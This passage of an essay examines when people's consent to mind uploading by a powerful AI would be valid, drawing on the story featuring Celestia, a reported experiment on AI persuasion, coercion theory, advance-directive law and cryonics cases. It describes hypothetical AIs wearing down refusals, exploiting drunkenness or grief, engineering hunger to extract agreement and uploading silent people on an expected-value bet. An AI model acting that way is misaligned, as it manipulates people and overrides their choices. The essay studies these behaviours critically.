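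Hanna presumably wanted people's answers to control what Celestia did. But Celestia's goal is to have people uploaded, and the only obstacle is that they must first say yes, so she tries to get them to say it. The rule also gives a no very little weight. According to fan commentary on TV Tropes, Celestia keeps asking however often people refuse, and a yes spoken in anger counts. Suppose an AI asks Ben once a day, and each time there is a 1 per cent chance that he snaps "Fine, yes!" His chance of getting through a year without saying it is 0.99 to the power of 365, or less than 3 per cent. The AI would almost certainly have his recorded agreement by then, although he refused on nearly every day he was asked.

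Requiring stricter wording might not help much. In the story *Size / / /*, published by Strange Horizons, an AI called Allocator asks a man whether he consents to a simulated tour. He replies, "I suppose so," but Allocator can't go ahead until it hears a literal "Yes." That makes his answer slightly clearer but leaves it just as unclear whether he wants the tour. Similarly, if Hanna had forbidden Celestia to use alcohol, Celestia could have approached Lars after a funeral instead. It would be better to give the AI nothing to gain from the answer, but that is hard if the AI cares about people and believes uploading is good for them. It would want Ben to agree for his own sake, and so might bend the same rules while believing it was right to do so.

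Celestia may not alter an uploaded mind without permission either. Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that she could have changed him to enjoy it. He asks why she didn't arrange for him to want the change. She stares at him, and he realises that she just did. He gives his permission and is happier afterwards. Gwern Branwen, in *MLP*, reports that readers split about evenly between calling the story's world a utopia and a horrifying dystopia. The ponies' happiness doesn't settle whether they agreed to become ponies, for the same reasons that later approval is a poor substitute for consent.

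Readers discussing Lars online disagreed about which ways of changing someone's mind count as persuasion. One of them would let an AI change his mind with facts, with new moral arguments or by pointing out conflicts among his own preferences, but not by humming a tune that happened to overwrite a preference in his brain. Another answered that an AI far cleverer than a human would never need such a method. Because everyone's preferences are inconsistent, it could get the same result through a series of small, acceptable steps. If that is right, the AI could avoid every forbidden method and still choose what people end up wanting.

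### How persuasive is AI already?

Celestia's powers are fictional, but researchers have started to measure how persuasive real AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

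The AI systems moved opinion 13 or 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Ordinary people recruited online moved it 4.7 points more, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved it 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of the debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their score rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 below the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

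In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including studies of voters in the United States,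 Canada and Poland, that also suggest facts and evidence are what persuade people. Findings conflict on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

A ban on flattery or psychological profiling would therefore not remove the AI's main advantage. Whether that advantage undermines consent depends on why extra claims persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell. Each claim may add some weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. In both cases, people are at least responding to reasons. But some people may just assume that anyone with so much to say must be right. If Ana agreed to a destructive scan on that basis, her decision would not be informed.

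No one has tested whether an AI can talk people into being uploaded, and giving up one's brain is a far bigger decision than giving away 21 pence. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and most of them probably cared less about the policies than Ben cares about staying alive. A husband's opinion or a face-to-face conversation might influence someone more than anything the AI typed. But the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand, and Chloe has never thought about uploading.

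The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new decision about giving after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring for politics, because a voter persuaded months before an election may change her mind before she votes. But an AI could scan someone the same day it persuaded her to upload, before the effect had time to fade.

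### Threats, offers and a worse starting point

An AI that controls people's alternatives may not need to persuade them to upload. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's estimates imagined an AI manoeuvring people into choosing between dying, living at some modest standard, and uploading to live perhaps a thousand times better. He called uploading under those conditions "pretty ambiguous consent at best". How ambiguous it is depends largely on how people came to face those options.

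If the AI threatens to burn down Ana's house unless she uploads, her yes is invalid, because she would have kept her house if the AI had left her alone. If the AI tells her that her life in town will continue as before, but that she could have a thousand times more as an upload, that is an offer, and she can turn it down without losing anything she had. It is still an offer, not a threat, even if it is very good. However, research ethics committees worry that large payments tempt volunteers to ignore risks, and the AI should make sure that the offer hasn't stopped Ana from thinking about BioDave.

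Now suppose that the AI secretly ruins the harvest and then makes Ana the same offer. It doesn't threaten her, and uploading is better than going hungry. Her yes still doesn't excuse the AI, because the AI created the hunger that makes her say it. If a flood had ruined the harvest and the AI could do nothing except offer uploading, her yes could be valid. A patient with gangrene can validly agree to lose his leg, even though the alternative is death, because the surgeon didn't cause the gangrene.

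The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Coercion* (1969), imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what he is owed. An AI that had kept people poor for twenty years could likewise say that it was only adding an option when it offered to upload them. Answering it requires saying what people are owed, which is at least the lives they would have had if the AI had not interfered.

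The case is harder to judge if the AI didn't ruin the harvest but could easily feed everyone, and offers only uploading. Joel Feinberg discussed a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving operation if the mother sleeps with him. Many people think he is coercing her, even though he has given her an option she lacked. The AI's offer is similar, but the AI would give up much less by helping unconditionally. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would take a negligible share of a powerful AI's resources. An AI that controls the food supply also isn't a bystander to hunger. If it lets people go hungry because hungry people upload, it is using their hunger to pressure them, and their agreement doesn't authorise it to upload them.

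The AI may sometimes still be right to act on the agreement. If it has wrecked the climate beyond repair and Ana begs to be uploaded before the air runs out, it should probably do as she asks. But it can't cite her request as proof that it has treated her fairly.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, summarises a more generous scenario, in which a tax on computing pays for a very large welfare system. People may merge with machines and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay on Earth unaugmented. Agreeing to upload is more meaningful as consent in that world because people who refuse can still live well.

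### Pressure that nobody intends

People can also lose good alternatives without anyone planning it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict what would happen if companies could run emulated minds, or "ems", and copy them cheaply. Employers could make another worker whenever one was worth more than its hardware, so wages would fall to about the cost of running an em. Biological humans could not live on those wages. Those who owned shares or land might become rich as the economy boomed, but those with only their labour to sell would need charity, insurance or public support.

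A plumber in Hanson's world might upload because he could no longer pay the rent. Nobody has threatened him, and his situation is like that of a weaver who moved to the city for factory work after power looms were introduced. People usually accept the weaver's contract with the factory as valid, even if they think he deserved better. Unlike the weaver, though, the plumber couldn't return to his old life. He may also be mistaken about his job prospects. Hanson expects employers to copy mostly a few hundred exceptionally productive people, so an ordinary plumber who uploads to find work might have to compete with many copies of the best plumber in the world. The AI should tell him this before he decides.

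Other pressures have nothing to do with wages. Chloe might follow her sister because she can't bear to stay behind. People often make large sacrifices for their families, so this needn't invalidate her consent. Refusing may also become harder as services close. If 9,000 of the town's 10,000 people upload, the school may close and the last doctor may leave. Each of the 9,000 may have consented validly, and each made refusing slightly harder for the next person. But if the AI runs the economy, it can usually keep the doctor's surgery open and pay refusers an income. If it chooses not to, the pressure is no longer unintended.

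### Safeguards against a better persuader

Independent advisers could help Ana spot what the AI has left out. They should include someone who thinks uploading is death, and their pay should not depend on what she decides. But the AI may supply most of the advisers' information, and it can also persuade them. The debaters who studied their AI opponent closely still lost to it, and a future AI would presumably win by more. Ana could consult a second AI, but she could not easily tell whether it shared the first one's mistakes or aims.

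In the experiments, slowing the AI down to human speed removed its lead over the coached debaters. But Ana still faces a persuader about as good as some of the best debaters in the world, one that never gets tired and can talk to her every day.

The fading effects are a good argument for a waiting period. If Ana had to give the same answer on three dates several months apart, an outburst or a single persuasive conversation would be unlikely to decide the matter. The AI would have to avoid the subject between those dates, because otherwise it could renew the effect, and researchers haven't yet measured what repeated conversations do. Even then, it could influence her answer by arranging for her to lose her job. A long wait would also be cruel to people who are dying, so they would need a shorter one, but this would give an AI that wanted more agreements a reason to tell people they had little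 time left.

A rule against penalising refusal would protect Ben's home, income and medical care, and would stop the AI from asking him again every morning, but it could not stop his friends from leaving. The AI might also obey the rule while improving life for uploads and letting everything else slowly fall behind, so the rule would have to guarantee refusers a decent standard of living as well as forbid punishments. A capable enough AI could perhaps persuade people that a declining town was decent enough. But the decline would be harder to hide than a slanted argument, because Ben could notice that the heating was off without having to out-argue the AI.

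## Can an advance directive settle the matter?

Ana and Ben can speak for themselves today, but either could have a stroke tomorrow. Each could prepare by writing an advance directive, a statement made while competent about what others may or may not do to them later. Ben's would forbid uploading, and Ana's would ask for it. Existing law protects refusals much more strongly than requests, and no legislature has had to consider an upload who wakes up and disagrees with what the writer signed.

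### How the law treats an advance refusal

Sections 24 to 26 of England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* let people refuse a treatment in advance. The person must be at least eighteen, have capacity at the time, and specify the treatment, though everyday language will do. A valid and applicable refusal has the same effect as one made with capacity when the question of treatment arises.

A person's advance refusal stops being valid if she withdraws it while she has capacity, if she later gives someone a lasting power of attorney over the same decision, or if she does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. Even a valid refusal does not apply if she can still decide for herself, if the treatment or circumstances differ from those she specified, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that something she did not foresee would have changed her mind. A refusal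 of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, be signed by her and a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

The barrister Alex Ruck Keene explains in *Advance Decisions* (2026) that a treatment counts as life-sustaining if the person providing health care considers it necessary to sustain life. An AI that thinks people survive uploading would therefore count a scan of the dying Ben as life-sustaining. Ben should write that he refuses the scan even if his life is at risk, though he may see no reason to, because he thinks the scan would kill him. The Act also lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment while a court decides whether a refusal is valid. That makes sense for a ventilator, which doctors can switch off if the court upholds the refusal. But if the AI scanned Ben while the court was deciding, a ruling in his favour would come too late to prevent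 the scan.

Small mistakes can be dangerous too. Ruck Keene describes a man with motor neurone disease, known in court as XB, who could communicate only by moving his eyes. His refusal was on a form from the internet, and a professional had filled in its "valid until" box without discussing the date with him. The dispute reached a judge a few days before that date. If she had not found that XB never agreed to a time limit, his refusal would have expired while he was awake and unable to make another. Hospitals can also fail to follow a directive. One gave Brenda Grant artificial nutrition for 22 months against her written wishes, and later paid her family £45,000.

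Under the Act, people can use an advance decision only to refuse treatment. The official code of practice says that nobody has a legal right to demand a specific treatment, either now or in advance. Ana's request for a scan would count as evidence of her wishes when others decided what was in her best interests, but it would not oblige anyone to scan her. One reason for this rule is that a binding demand could force doctors to use scarce beds or do something they think harmful. An AI with plenty of scanners couldn't refuse on grounds of scarcity. But if it held a biological theory of survival, it would regard scanning Ana as killing her, and her signature could hardly oblige it to do that. Her directive is more useful as permission, because an AI that was already willing to scan her would know what she had agreed to and would not have to rely on her relatives' guesses.

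### Two cases about blood

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them. On 30 June 1979, Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a car crash. In her purse, a nurse found a signed card, undated and unwitnessed, in which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood in all circumstances. Dr David Shulman knew about the card but gave her blood when her condition worsened, and continued after her daughter arrived and objected. He did not know whether Malette still held her religious beliefs, whether her family had pressed her to sign, or whether she had understood the risks.

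She recovered and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and might well have saved her life, but held him liable for battery, which is touching someone without consent, and awarded her $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). The judges said Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient if he had had evidence that the card did not express her wishes, but he had only speculation. They said his inability to explain the risks to her made no difference, and he had no right to second-guess whether her decision was reasonable or to judge her religious principles.

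Malette believed that accepting blood would give her a few more decades but deprive her of resurrection and eternal life, while Shulman believed she would die needlessly without it. The court had to decide only whether the refusal was really hers, not whether her belief was true. An AI could treat Ben's refusal the same way, even though his reasons are not religious. Ruck Keene quotes an Australian judge who held in 2009 that a valid refusal may rest on religious, social or moral grounds, "or indeed on no apparent rational grounds".

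Ben's case is weaker than Malette's in one respect. The Ontario judges noted that Malette had refused a single procedure that the public knew and understood. Few people understand uploading that well, and a card reading "No uploading" would not make clear whether Ben also refused gradual replacement or a scan that left his brain intact.

Some critics think courts trust such cards too much. An article in the Canadian magazine Healthy Debate (2016) argues that the Watchtower Society, which directs the Jehovah's Witnesses, misstates the risks and benefits of blood and encourages shunning, so many believers lack the information and freedom to make a valid choice. It advises doctors to set aside legally doubtful cards and seek consent only when the patient is alone. The worry is reasonable, since someone who signs for fear of losing her family has not chosen freely. But ignoring every card would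 override the people who meant what they signed. The AI could avoid much of this problem by talking to Ben privately while he is well, to make sure he isn't refusing just because his friends would shun him for agreeing.

The second case shows how officials can overlook a refusal even when a patient has recorded it properly. Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness from Soria in Spain, registered a directive in August 2017 refusing blood under any circumstances. In June 2018 she had severe internal bleeding, and she refused blood again on a hospital form. The hospital sent her by ambulance to one in Madrid known for treating patients without transfusions. While she was on the way, three doctors in Madrid faxed a judge to ask how to proceed. They wrote that the patient had "verbally" rejected "all types of treatment", although she had refused only blood, and had done so in writing. An hour later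 the judge, who did not know the patient's name, authorised whatever treatment would save her life. Pindo Mulla was fully alert when she arrived, but nobody told her about the judge's decision or the imminent operation. Surgeons removed her uterus and gave her three transfusions.

In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for private life, and awarded her €12,000. The court left each country to decide whether to make advance directives binding, but said that if a country does, its system has to work. It also said that a refusal of life-saving treatment must be clear, specific and current, and that if reasonable efforts in an emergency don't resolve reasonable doubts about the refusal, doctors should protect the patient's life.

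An AI would have less excuse than the Madrid hospital, because it could search every register in a second and telephone Ben's wife while the ambulance was moving. But the rule about remaining doubts does not transfer well to uploading. Everyone agrees that a transfusion helps keep a bleeding patient's body alive, but theories of survival disagree about whether a scan would save Ben. An AI following a rule to protect life when in doubt would scan him if it held a psychological theory, and would not if it held a biological one. The rule would need to be more specific. It could say, for example, that the AI should treat Ben's body but not scan him when there is doubt about his refusal. That might deny Ben his last chance to survive if he had secretly changed his mind, but a rule to scan him might kill him against his written instructions if he had not.

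### May an earlier self bind a later one?

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he knew. She liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the story. Dworkin imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she ever developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

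Dworkin thinks the directive has authority over Margo's treatment. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a life as a whole has gone well. Margo can no longer judge her critical interests, but she still has them, and when she could judge them, she decided she did not want her life to end in dementia. Dworkin accepts that doctors might still find themselves unable to withhold treatment from a conscious person who wasn't refusing it.

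The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people often sign directives with little idea of what dementia would be like for them. A competent patient who learns more can revise her decision, but Margo can't. Many people also care more about enjoying their days than about the overall shape of their lives. Dresser would give priority to the woman who is enjoying her life now. In earlier work, she had used Parfit's ideas to suggest that if dementia breaks enough psychological connections, the patient may no longer be the person who signed. The directive would then be one person's instruction to let another die, and Dworkin's argument would fail because it assumes that Margo is the same person throughout.

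English judges have moved some way towards Dresser's position. In a 2021 case described by Ruck Keene, *Re PW*, the judge held that what people say and do after losing capacity can undo an earlier refusal if it is clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. In an earlier case, a judge thought a patient's fleeting remarks about accepting treatment would not be enough. People also cannot bind doctors in advance to ignore their later behaviour. Ruck Keene points out that if only behaviour before the loss of capacity counted, doctors might have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it.

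Suppose Ben develops dementia at eighty. He has forgotten why he objected to uploading, and he tells the AI that he would love to live in the simulated town with Ana. Dworkin's argument supports holding him to his refusal. Dresser's approach favours whatever is good for him now, but that depends on whether he would survive uploading to experience the town. Even if his words revoked his refusal, they would not be consent, because he no longer understands what a scan is. Someone would still have to decide what was best for him, and Ruck Keene cites a judge who thought such a decision should take into account the self-determination a person loses when his directive fails. The AI should not scan Ben on the basis of his remark about the town, but it could let him talk to Ana's upload by video.

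### Can Ana order her upload's deletion?

Ana is afraid of living for ever, so she writes in her directive that the AI must delete her upload after ten years. Ten years later, the upload is mentally competent, enjoys its life and asks the AI to ignore the instruction.

If the upload is Ana, she is a competent adult who has changed her mind. Under the English rules, her directive would not apply while she could decide for herself, and she could withdraw it without writing anything down. If the upload is somebody else, Ana had no more right to order its death than a mother has to order her adult daughter's. The AI may not delete the upload in either case, so it does not have to settle whether the upload is Ana. Dworkin's argument would not support following the directive either, because it concerns people who can no longer judge how their lives should go.

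Ana's instructions have more authority before the upload wakes. If the AI scans her brain as she is dying and stores the recording, she can forbid anyone to run it. A competent adult may refuse to be rescued, so the AI may obey her even if she could survive as the upload and obeying means letting her die. Likewise, if a thief scanned Ben despite his directive, the AI should follow his instruction to erase the recording without running it. But if the thief had already started the upload, erasing it would kill whoever had woken up. If the upload shared Ben's convictions and asked to be switched off, the AI would have to consider that as the upload's own request.

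The case is harder if Ana's upload is damaged. Suppose it is confused and cannot make decisions, but is as contented as Margo, and Ana had told the AI to delete any upload in that state. Even Dworkin's argument would support deletion only if the upload were Ana. If the AI thought the upload was no more likely than not to be Ana, deleting it would carry at least an even chance of killing someone else on Ana's instructions, so the AI should probably keep it running. If the upload were in severe distress that nobody could relieve, its own interests would also favour stopping it, whoever it was.

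### Cryonics and the relatives

Cryonics, the preservation of a body or head at low temperature after death in the hope of reviving the person, has already led to court cases about directives of this kind. In 2004, Orville Richardson, a pharmacist in Iowa, arranged for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation to preserve his head. According to Casebriefs' *Alcor Life Extension Foundation v. Richardson*, he signed a consent form, an agreement with Alcor and a will donating his remains to cryonics research. When he died in 2009, his relatives buried him without telling Alcor. Alcor asked a court to make them approve an exhumation at Alcor's expense. The court refused, but the Iowa Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Alcor v. Richardson* (2010).

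Richardson's siblings argued that digging him up was pointless because even Alcor had conceded that the procedure would not work after he had been buried for so long. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract* reports that the judges declined to make the "scientific and philosophical judgments" that this argument required. Like the judges in Malette's case, they upheld a person's wishes without deciding whether the beliefs behind them were true.

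Ana can't demand a scan, but Richardson's wishes could bind his relatives because the law treated his body as a gift. According to Alcor's *Iowa Court of Appeals Upholds Cryopreservation Wishes* (2010), the judges applied the law that lets people donate their bodies, as a California court had done for cryonics in 1992, and so ranked Alcor's claim above the siblings'. Richardson was legally dead, and Alcor wanted the gift. The same law would not help Ana while she is alive, since a doctor who destroyed her brain to scan it could presumably be charged with homicide.

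Other families have disagreed about what the dead person wanted. Mary Robbins of Colorado signed up with Alcor in 2006. After she died of cancer in 2010, her relatives said she had changed her mind in her last days, but a judge awarded her remains to Alcor. The baseball player Ted Williams, who died in 2002, is the best-known person in cryonic storage. A law review note by Mohammed (2024) presents his freezing as his own request. But his will had asked for cremation. Two of his children produced a later note that supported freezing him, and his eldest daughter disputed it. An AI could prevent many such disputes by regularly asking people what they want and letting someone independent keep recordings of their answers.

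### An example directive

Ana's directive should begin with the method: "I agree to gradual replacement or, if that is impossible, to a destructive scan." Agreeing to "revival" would be too vague, because a client who expected doctors to repair her body might be uploaded instead. The 22 practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed rated emulation as the method most likely to become available first for people in storage today, but they disagreed about whether it would count as revival. Ben should refuse "any procedure that destroys, replaces or copies my brain in order to run my mind as software, even if my life is at risk".

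The directive also needs to say when Ana should be scanned. She might write, "Scan me when two doctors who do not work for the AI agree that I have less than a week to live." Vaguer wording, such as "when my life is no longer worth living", would leave the decision to whoever read the directive. She could wait until she was legally dead, but her brain would start to deteriorate. Most of the practitioners thought that tracing 95 per cent of a brain's synapses would more likely than not become impossible at some point between three hours and five days after the heart stopped, even with prompt cooling. Scanning her earlier would preserve more, but if uploading is death, it would take away the last days of her life. Only Ana can say which risk she prefers, and the law would have to change before anyone could scan her while she was alive.

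The clause on running the upload could be: "Start it only if the recording shows my brain's wiring intact. Otherwise store the recording and do not run it." Of 21 practitioners who answered a question about such evidence, 17 said traceable wiring would convince them that a brain had probably kept the information behind identity and most long-term memories. The other four said no indirect measure would. Ana should also forbid brief test runs, since each one might create a conscious being and then end it.

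Ana might limit copying by writing, "Never run more than one upload of me at a time." Without this clause, the AI could start ten uploads, each of which would remember owning her house and marrying her husband. Her directive should end once an upload is awake and competent, so the clause would bind the AI only until then. After that, the upload could decide for itself about further copies.

XB's case shows the danger of a fixed expiry date, but a permission Ana gave at thirty should not still authorise a scan at ninety if she has never looked at it again. She could write, "This permission lapses if I fail to renew it every five years while I am able to. If I lose capacity before a renewal is due, it remains in force." Ben's refusal should have no expiry date, because if it lapsed by accident, the AI might treat his silence as an opportunity to upload him. An accidental lapse is less serious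 for Ana, who can sign a new permission while she is competent.

Revoking the permission should be easy. Ana might write, "If I say no or try to leave, stop." The AI should then stop even if dementia or fear of the scanner has made her refuse something she had wanted for years. English law would not let her bind doctors to ignore such a refusal, and an AI should be at least as cautious about a scan it can't undo. If time allows, it can wait a day and ask her again. Ben worries instead that a persuasive AI will get him to withdraw his refusal. His directive could require him to confirm any withdrawal in person, while competent, on two dates at least six months apart, before a witness the AI did not choose.

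## May silence be treated as agreement?

Most people in the town will never write a directive, and many have no view to put in one. They are silent for different reasons, which weakens any argument by an AI that it may upload them all because none of them has objected. Finn is six months old and can't have a view. Omar, a lorry driver, is unconscious after a crash and will die within the hour. He could have answered yesterday, but nobody asked him. Chloe is healthy and awake, and the AI could ask her this afternoon.

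### The emergency exception

Doctors often treat unconscious patients without their consent. If Omar is unconscious with a ruptured spleen, a surgeon may remove it even though Omar hasn't agreed. English law justifies this by necessity. In *Re F* (1990), Lord Goff said that a doctor may treat an adult without consent when it is not practicable to communicate with the patient and a reasonable person acting in the patient's best interests would do the same. Necessity does not justify treatment against the patient's known wishes. If the patient will wake up soon, the doctor should do only what is reasonably required before then.

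Two Canadian cases illustrate that last limit. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found that one of the patient's testicles was diseased, and removed it. The judge accepted that leaving it would have endangered the man's health and possibly his life, and that it would have been unreasonable to wait. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found tumours in the wall of the woman's uterus, and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. The judge held him liable because she was in no immediate danger and he could have asked her when she woke up.

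An AI that scanned Chloe without asking her would have even less excuse than the doctor in the second case, because Chloe is already awake. Omar's situation is closer to the first case, since he is dying, can't answer, and as far as anyone knows has never refused.

But surgeons can rely on the emergency exception partly because they can safely guess what most patients want. Nearly everyone who is bleeding to death wants treatment, and the few who would refuse it can carry a card saying so, as Georgette Malette did. The AI can't guess as safely about uploading, and a man who has never heard of uploading has no reason to carry a card refusing it. The surgeon also expects Omar to wake up and make his own decisions again, whereas if the scan kills him, the person who wakes up will be somebody else. The exception still has some force in Omar's case, because if the AI is wrong to scan him, he will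 have lost at most an hour of unconscious life.

### Best interests when the benefit is disputed

When an adult can't decide, England's Mental Capacity Act requires others to act in his best interests. They must consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, what he has wanted, felt and believed, and what the people who care for him think. In *Aintree v James*, a 2013 case about a dying man, Lady Hale added that decision-makers should try to put themselves in the patient's place. People who do all this can still disagree. One doctor may think three more months on a ventilator are worth the discomfort and another may not, but they agree that the patient is the one who will live through those months.

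Two AIs could apply the best-interests test conscientiously and still disagree about whether to scan Omar. One with a psychological theory of survival would scan him, while one with a biological theory would not. In *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the Christian think tank Theos, Mladin (2024) argues that mind uploading is incoherent on both scientific and philosophical grounds. An AI that agreed would see no benefit to weigh.

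A defender of uploading children could point out that judges already settle disputed questions on children's behalf. When Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood for their baby, courts usually order the transfusion anyway. The US Supreme Court said in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves but not of their children, who are too young to choose. An AI might likewise want to rescue Finn from parents whose theory of survival it considers mistaken. However, the Witnesses and the judge agree that the baby will be alive next week if he gets the blood, and disagree only about how God will regard it, whereas Finn's parents and the AI disagree about whether he would survive the upload.

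Finn also loses very little by waiting. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off important choices that a child could later make for himself. Finn can still choose uploading at eighteen if he grows up in his body, but if the AI uploads him now, he can never grow up in it. The AI doesn't have much reason to hurry under psychological theories either, because a six-month-old has few memories and hardly any plans or settled character for an upload to continue.

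Some adults will never be able to choose. A woman with a severe lifelong intellectual disability may never understand what uploading is, so the AI can't wait for her answer, but it can still wait until she is dying. If she enjoys her garden and the company of her carers, nobody disputes that she benefits from staying in her body. Uploading her sooner would risk that for a benefit many people dispute.

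### Two dying children

Families have already had to decide whether to preserve a dying child in the hope of revival. In 2016, a fourteen-year-old English girl known in court as JS was dying of a rare cancer and wanted a cryonics company to freeze her body. Her mother supported her. Her father, who had not seen her since 2008, at first opposed the plan. He was afraid he would have to pay for it, and wrote that if she woke in 200 years, she might find no relatives and be left in "a desperate situation" in the United States. He later said he respected her decision, but then agreed only on conditions, including that he could see her body.

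JS did state her wish to be frozen, writing, "I want to have this chance. This is my wish." In *Re JS (Disposal of Body)*, the judge, Jackson (2016), had no doubt that she had the capacity to bring the case. But nobody under eighteen can make a will in England, so her parents would have had equal rights over her body. Jackson aimed only to remove this disadvantage, since even an adult in England can't legally bind others to follow her wishes about her body. He put the mother in charge of the arrangements and barred the father from interfering. He did not order anyone to freeze JS, and did not decide whether cryonics works or is right, or whether her wish was sensible. He also said that his decision set no precedent, and that another hospital or court might reach a different conclusion.

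The judge did have to consider JS's welfare, but he did so without deciding whether freezing her would do her any good. The main considerations were her wishes and her "acute emotional needs". All the hospital professionals felt deep unease about cryonics, but the hospital was willing to cooperate because the prospect of being frozen would reduce her distress. She could have this benefit while alive, even if nobody ever revived her. She died on 17 October, eleven days after the ruling, knowing that volunteers would preserve her body. Finn and Omar would get no such comfort from a plan they knew nothing about, so an AI could not justify uploading them in the same way.

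Matheryn Naovaratpong, from Thailand, was too young to have a wish of this kind. She developed brain cancer soon after her second birthday and died in Bangkok on 8 January 2015, shortly before her third. Her parents, both medical engineers, had arranged for Alcor to preserve her brain. *Frozen child*, a BBC report (Head, 2015), quotes her father as "100% confident" that such revivals will happen one day. Alcor is more cautious, calling its work an experiment and not promising that anyone will be revived.

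One can doubt the father's forecast and still think he and his wife were entitled to make the decision. According to Alcor, Matheryn had already been through chemotherapy, radiation and twelve operations, and a doctor had pronounced her dead before the team began. If her parents were wrong, they had spent a lot of money and given up an ordinary funeral, but they had not shortened her life. If Finn's parents had the AI scan their healthy baby and were wrong, he would lose perhaps eighty years. Parents' authority to take a chance for a child who has run out of alternatives does not extend to risking a healthy child's life.

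Reviving a child also creates duties that reviving an adult might not. Matheryn's father accepts that he will probably not meet her again, even though he and his wife also plan to be preserved. The family is collecting pictures and recordings so that she will know something about her earlier life. But a revived two-year-old would need someone to raise her, and an AI that started a toddler's upload would be responsible for finding that person or raising the toddler itself.

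### How many silent people would have to want it?

An AI might stop looking for agreement and treat uploading silent people as a bet. Let *q* be the share of silent people who would want to be uploaded. Suppose uploading benefits each of them by *B* and harms each of the others by *H*. If the AI knows nothing else about a silent person, the expected value of uploading them is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

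For Omar, *B* might be 10, because he will otherwise die, and *H* might be 2, because he has only an hour left to lose but might have hated the idea. The threshold would be 2/12, or about 17 per cent. For Chloe, *B* might be 1, because if she wants to be uploaded, the AI can upload her after asking, and skipping the question only gives her an earlier start. *H* might be 10, because she could lose the rest of her life. The threshold would then be 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

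These weights are only illustrative. If Omar would have been horrified at a copy moving in with his children, *H* might be 10 for him too, and his threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The AI's theory of survival also affects the weights. An AI that was nearly sure that uploading kills might set *B* at 0.1 even for a dying man, giving a threshold of 95 per cent. The formula therefore doesn't settle the dispute over survival, but it shows how much more confident of agreement the AI should be before uploading people it could simply ask.

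Some objections remain even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Suppose 1,000 people are in Omar's position and 20 per cent of them would want uploading. The AI uploads all 1,000, producing 2,000 units of benefit for 200 people and 1,600 units of harm for the other 800. This is a net gain of 400 units over doing nothing, but 800 people who would have refused have had their brains destroyed and their minds copied, and none of them agreed to be harmed for the sake of the other 200.

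The AI could reasonably reply that leaving all 1,000 alone sacrifices the 200 who would have wanted to be saved. For the same reason, doctors do not wait for certainty about an unconscious patient's wishes. But a person's right not to have his brain destroyed is usually stronger than his claim to be rescued by a method that may not work. Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to justify uploading people, though failing it is a good reason not to.

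### What people say about uploading

There is little evidence about how large *q* is. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, recruited 128 people online and showed them a website about two fictional uploads, with clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Participants spent an average of 71 minutes on it. At the end, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body were dying, and many others were unsure. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would upload and almost twice as many said they would not.

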